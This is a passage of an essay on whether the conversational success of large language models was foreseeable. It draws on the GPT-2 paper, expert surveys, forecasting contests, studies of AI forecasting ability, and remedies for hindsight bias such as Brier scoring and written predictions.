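The clearest early prediction is in OpenAI's GPT-2 paper from February 2019. Alec Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough language model would learn to carry out tasks that people demonstrate in text, because this helps to predict the text. They had some evidence from a test of answering questions about a document in conversation. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 without any training on the task, compared with about 89 for people. But they also said that GPT-2's performance without task-specific training was still far from usable in practice.

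OpenAI then spent heavily on the idea. In January 2020 its researchers reported that the loss fell along a smooth curve as models, data and computing power grew, and the company went on to train GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. That spending is better evidence of confidence than a remark in an interview. Still, OpenAI's researchers suggested in the GPT-3 paper that prediction alone might not be enough, and the company did not foresee everything its models would be able to do. Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, quotes a report of a talk by Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-3. Amodei said that the company found unanticipated abilities during training, such as speaking Italian and writing Python, and learned from a user's tweet that the model could also make websites in JavaScript.

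Some people did predict the result, at least in outline, but this is weak evidence that it was obvious, because people predict a great many things. If 300 people each make a different bold forecast with a 1 per cent chance of coming true, and the forecasts are independent, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will come true. The GPT-2 team deserves more credit than a lucky guesser would, because they gave a reason, had measurements and went on to test the idea. Aaronson was less impressed by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's forecasts were among the few that fit what happened after 2012, but he had made others that seemed to Aaronson too precise to come from any sound method.

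### Whether anyone could have worked it out

Aaronson writes that "even with hindsight" he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted the result. He adds that theorists still can't say which abilities will appear at which scale, and that the progress has been almost entirely empirical.

Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, went further in a comment on Aaronson's post. He wrote that theorists in 2010 thought they understood learning reasonably well, and that their theory suggested such progress should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. He concluded that they had greatly overestimated both their understanding of the theory and the complexity of human intelligence. If Belkin is right, someone who reasoned carefully from the accepted theory in 2010 would have reached the wrong conclusion.

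Deriving the result in 2015 would have required three things that nobody had established. The loss would have to keep falling as networks grew. Training would have to find weights that also worked on new conversations. And the lower loss would have to come partly from keeping track of what speakers knew and wanted, although better guesses at common words could have accounted for most of it.

In early 2020, OpenAI charted how loss fell as language models grew, and in the same month Adiwardana's team reported that versions of the Meena chatbot with lower perplexity were better to talk to. Anyone who combined the two findings could have forecast that larger models would chat better. The forecast would have been reasonable but uncertain, since Adiwardana's team didn't know whether their trend would continue.

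*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* puts the change at about the same time. The post is partly about the failure to foresee the public reaction to ChatGPT, and its writer wonders whether the feeling that one "could've seen it coming" is just hindsight bias. The writer thinks that expecting people to single out today's kind of language model as a serious possibility before GPT-2 would have been asking a lot, but that a moment like ChatGPT's release became foreseeable, at least as a possibility, somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

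### What informed people expected

The best evidence about expectations before GPT-2 comes from a 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, and 352 replied, 21 per cent of those contacted. Katja Grace repeated the survey with the same questions in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

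Scott Alexander compared the two sets of answers with what had happened by 2023. At first sight, as Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, describes it, the 2016 group did astonishingly well. Six milestones came earlier than their median forecast and six later, and only one fell outside their 90 per cent range. The 2022 group did terribly. Nine milestones came earlier than expected and none later, and some had already happened when the researchers answered. These are some of the milestones closest to conversation, with poker for comparison:

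| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Achieved, by Alexander's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a history essay for a high school class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
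| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |

Researchers should forecast better as an event gets closer, so Alexander began to doubt that the 2016 group had known much. He suggests that people with no real model of the future pick a number of years that sounds reasonable. In 2016 the researchers predicted that AI would give good answers to questions without a definite correct answer in ten years, and in 2022 they again said ten years. The forecast dates would have moved by six years between the surveys if everyone had done this on every question, and would not have moved if everyone had known the dates. The median forecast moved by three years. Some of the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts may therefore have been luck, because the standard guesses happened to fall near the right year.

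Grace's figures are another reason for caution. Alexander says the 2016 group expected school essays in 2023, the right year, but Grace and colleagues give 2026 in their summary of the same survey. They fixed a probability in some questions and a year in others, got different answers, and averaged the two, which may explain the gap. The wording made an even larger difference to the main forecast. When asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the surveyed researchers gave an average forecast of 45 years. When Grace's team asked about every occupation instead, the forecast was 122 years.

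According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, games and robotics advanced more slowly than the researchers had expected in 2016, while language and programming advanced faster. The even split between early and late therefore hides a tendency to underestimate progress in language. Grace also asked when the milestones would come but not how, so someone who gave the right year for essays might have expected a completely different kind of program to write them.

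In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores that models would reach on several tests by June 2022. One test was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests. The best model at the time scored about 7 per cent on it. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent and thought anything above 20 very unlikely, but the result was 50 per cent. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, they expected 57 per cent and the result was 68. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the forecasters did, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress.

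Chance partly explains the size of the forecasters' error on MATH. Google published the record score one day before the deadline. If it had waited two more days, the best published score would still have been about 7 per cent, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. They would still have been wrong about the longer term, because they didn't expect scores above 50 per cent until 2025. They also didn't underestimate progress on every test. On one that measured whether image classifiers could resist deliberate tampering, they expected 70 per cent and the result was 67.

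These tests measure knowledge and problem-solving, not conversation, but the forecasts about them show that a year after GPT-3, people were poor at predicting what better language models would do. Later forecasts were better. The July 2023 results fell near the middle of the ranges Steinhardt had predicted, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so the earlier failures don't show that progress on these tests was impossible to forecast.

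The benefit of that experience has been limited. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent in September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

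These misses are not all independent. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether it would stay fast, so he often forecast something in between. It stayed fast, which made everyone who had done the same look too cautious on many questions at once. If it had slowed, the company leaders would have looked foolish. Still, people who find the success of language models obvious in retrospect should have had an advantage in forecasting what came next, and few forecasters, including experts, seem to have had one.

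### Whether experts can predict research results

Part of the difficulty may be that AI research is hard to predict even for the people who do it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from recent conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules, and asked 25 specialists in language processing which idea had worked better in the experiments. Five specialists judged each of the 45 pairs, and each judgement took about nine minutes.

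The majority vote was right for 48.9 per cent of the pairs, about as good as tossing a coin. When Wen and colleagues kept only the best specialist on each topic, accuracy was 60.0 per cent, but they had picked these people by their scores on the same pairs, which inflates the figure. Individual specialists agreed with the majority of their group 75 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence of a shared view of the field, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 per cent of the time.

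The team trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and it got 64.4 per cent of the same 45 right, and 77 per cent of a larger set. On the 45 pairs, it got only seven more right than the majority vote did, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The team also tried training the model to write out its reasoning before each prediction, but its accuracy on the larger set was then only about 48 per cent. The model had evidently learned to predict results but not to give useful reasons for them.

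Predicting which of two similar methods will work better is in some ways harder than foreseeing a broad trend. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust a specialist who says that a particular result was bound to happen, but weaker reason to think that nobody could have foreseen the general effect of larger models.

AI models are better at explaining scientific advances than at predicting them, a gap that resembles hindsight. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and tested six models on those published after their training data ended. When the question named an advance and offered four possible methods, GPT-5.4 chose the right method 79 per cent of the time. When it had to say whether an advance would happen by a certain date,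 it was right 49 per cent of the time, less than the 57 per cent it would have scored by always answering "no". The question about methods implies that researchers are likely to succeed, and with that information the model was good at saying how. All six models also tended to expect advances later than they came.

When people and GPT-4o, an older model, were given the same background information and asked whether AI advances would happen, the people were right 73 per cent of the time and the model 52.5 per cent. But the people took part after many of the events had occurred. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised, though such knowledge can be hard to set aside, as Fischhoff's students show.

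Newer systems may do better, at least on general questions about world events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported AI results close to those of the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professionals outperformed a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the margin was too small to distinguish from chance.

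### Testing the explanation against failure

Hinton and Sutskever argue that predicting what people say requires modelling the people. This was just as true for the subtitle chatbot in 2015, whose loss would also have been lower if it had consistently answered as a lawyer. So the argument can't by itself explain why later models succeeded where that one failed.

If progress had stopped there, people could have pointed to an explanation that researchers had already published. Later in 2015, Jiwei Li and colleagues noted that networks trained in this way tended to answer "I don't know" to any question. They suggested that the training objective, making the human reply as probable as possible, was unsuitable for conversation. Part of the trouble was how programs chose replies. If "I don't know" has a probability of 2 per cent and a thousand more interesting replies share the other 98, a program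 that picks the most probable reply will say "I don't know", even if its probabilities are perfect. In 2015 a sensible person could therefore have cited the objective as a reason to expect either success or failure.

The argument is also only that a program must keep track of the speakers if it is to predict dialogue extremely well. Someone who was sure that machines couldn't do that could have accepted the argument and concluded that machines' predictions would stop improving. Readers can easily take Mahoney's version, in which prediction is at least as hard as artificial intelligence, as a reason to doubt that prediction would lead to artificial intelligence.

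Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with adjusting an explanation afterwards. Let A be an account that gave later chatbots a 50 per cent chance of success, and B one that gave them 90 per cent. After a success,

$$\frac{P(B\mid\text{success})}{P(A\mid\text{success})}=\frac{0.9}{0.5}\cdot\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}$$

so B gains on A by a factor of 1.8. After a failure, the factor would have been 0.1/0.5, and B would have lost ground by a factor of five. Someone who held A in 2015 and now says that it made success nearly certain is claiming B's reward without having taken B's risk.

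A better explanation has to include something that changed. The objective hardly changed, but by 2020 almost everything else had. Transformers had replaced the older kind of network. The subtitles came to roughly a billion words, while Meena was trained on 40 billion and GPT-3 on hundreds of billions of tokens. The newer models could also use much more of the preceding conversation, in text that often showed who was speaking. An explanation that combines the objective with these changes could have been proved wrong, for example if the loss had levelled off at the size of GPT-2, or if it had kept falling while people found the replies no better. Neither happened, so the explanation has some support, but it doesn't establish how much each change contributed.

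The view that a language model only predicts words could also have explained the opposite result. Its supporters now say that mimicry was bound to produce fluent conversation, but if chatbots had stayed as they were in 2015, the same people could have said that a mimic was bound to be incoherent. Bender and Koller made a prediction in their octopus paper, and the part about a simple addition problem turned out to be wrong. Their prediction was still more useful than an explanation that fits any result. Interpretability researchers also risk fitting an explanation to what they have already seen when they label a feature after reading the passages where it is active.

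### Surprise is not proof of mystery

Experts' surprise at the result is evidence of what they had expected, but much weaker evidence of how well anyone can explain the models now. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years, and said in 2023 that the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a US Senate committee the same year that the leap to systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. Planned Obsolescence quotes both to show what experts had expected.

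People often understand a thing only after it has surprised them. Nobody knew of the Pizza method of adding until Zhong's team found it in a network. An explanation found afterwards can still be good if it predicts something new, as theirs did. Belkin's surprise showed that something was wrong with the theory he had relied on.

People may also say that nobody saw it coming because they remember selectively. That claim leaves out Radford's team, the researchers who bet on scale and those who predicted roughly the right year for AI to write school essays. It also tends to leave out people who had the idea and dropped it, as Aaronson did. The claim can be convenient for someone who dismissed GPT-2 in 2019, who looks better if nobody could have known. In a review of research on hindsight bias, Pezzo notes that self-serving motives seem to strengthen the bias in some cases and reduce it in others.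 The same person may have reason to remember a success as foreseeable and a mistake as unavoidable.

Aaronson criticizes himself more harshly. In 2009 he said that human-level AI might, for all he knew, take thousands of years, and he thought he was expressing great uncertainty. He now sees that he asked for proof only from people who expected dramatic change, not from those who expected things to stay much the same.

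### Guarding against both mistakes

The simplest protection is to write predictions down with a date, a probability and a rule for deciding who was right. A common way to score them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{score}=(p-o)^2$$

A lower Brier score means a more accurate forecast. Someone who gave good chatbots a 30 per cent chance of arriving scores 0.49 once the chatbots arrive. If the same person later remembers having said 70 per cent, the score falls to 0.09, and nobody can correct it without a record of the original forecast.

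Writing down a prediction may not reduce hindsight bias in the person who made it. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Those who had registered their plans in advance found their results neither more nor less expected than those who hadn't. The researchers chose whether to register, so the study can't rule out an effect. But the main benefit of a written prediction is that other people can read it, however its author feels later.

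Another precaution is to explain the opposite result. Slovic and Fischhoff found that people showed less hindsight bias about scientific results, though still some, if they first considered how they would have explained a different outcome. For language models, this means using only what people knew in 2015 to write the best possible explanation of why next-token prediction would fail to produce conversation, then comparing it with the explanation of why it succeeded. If both are equally convincing, the explanation of the success is missing something.

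It would help to have judges who don't know the outcome, like Fischhoff's first group, but almost everyone has now heard of chatbots. A language model trained only on text from before 2015 might stand in for them, but if it could discuss the question sensibly, it would itself be an example of the result being judged. Researchers can more easily test their explanations on results that nobody has seen yet. Before the next large model comes out, supporters of each view could name conversations that they expect it to handle or fail at, and give a probability for each. Interpretability researchers could also predict which change to the model's internal activity will alter a given reply. Each group should also write down in advance which results would count against its view, because almost any result can be made to fit afterwards.
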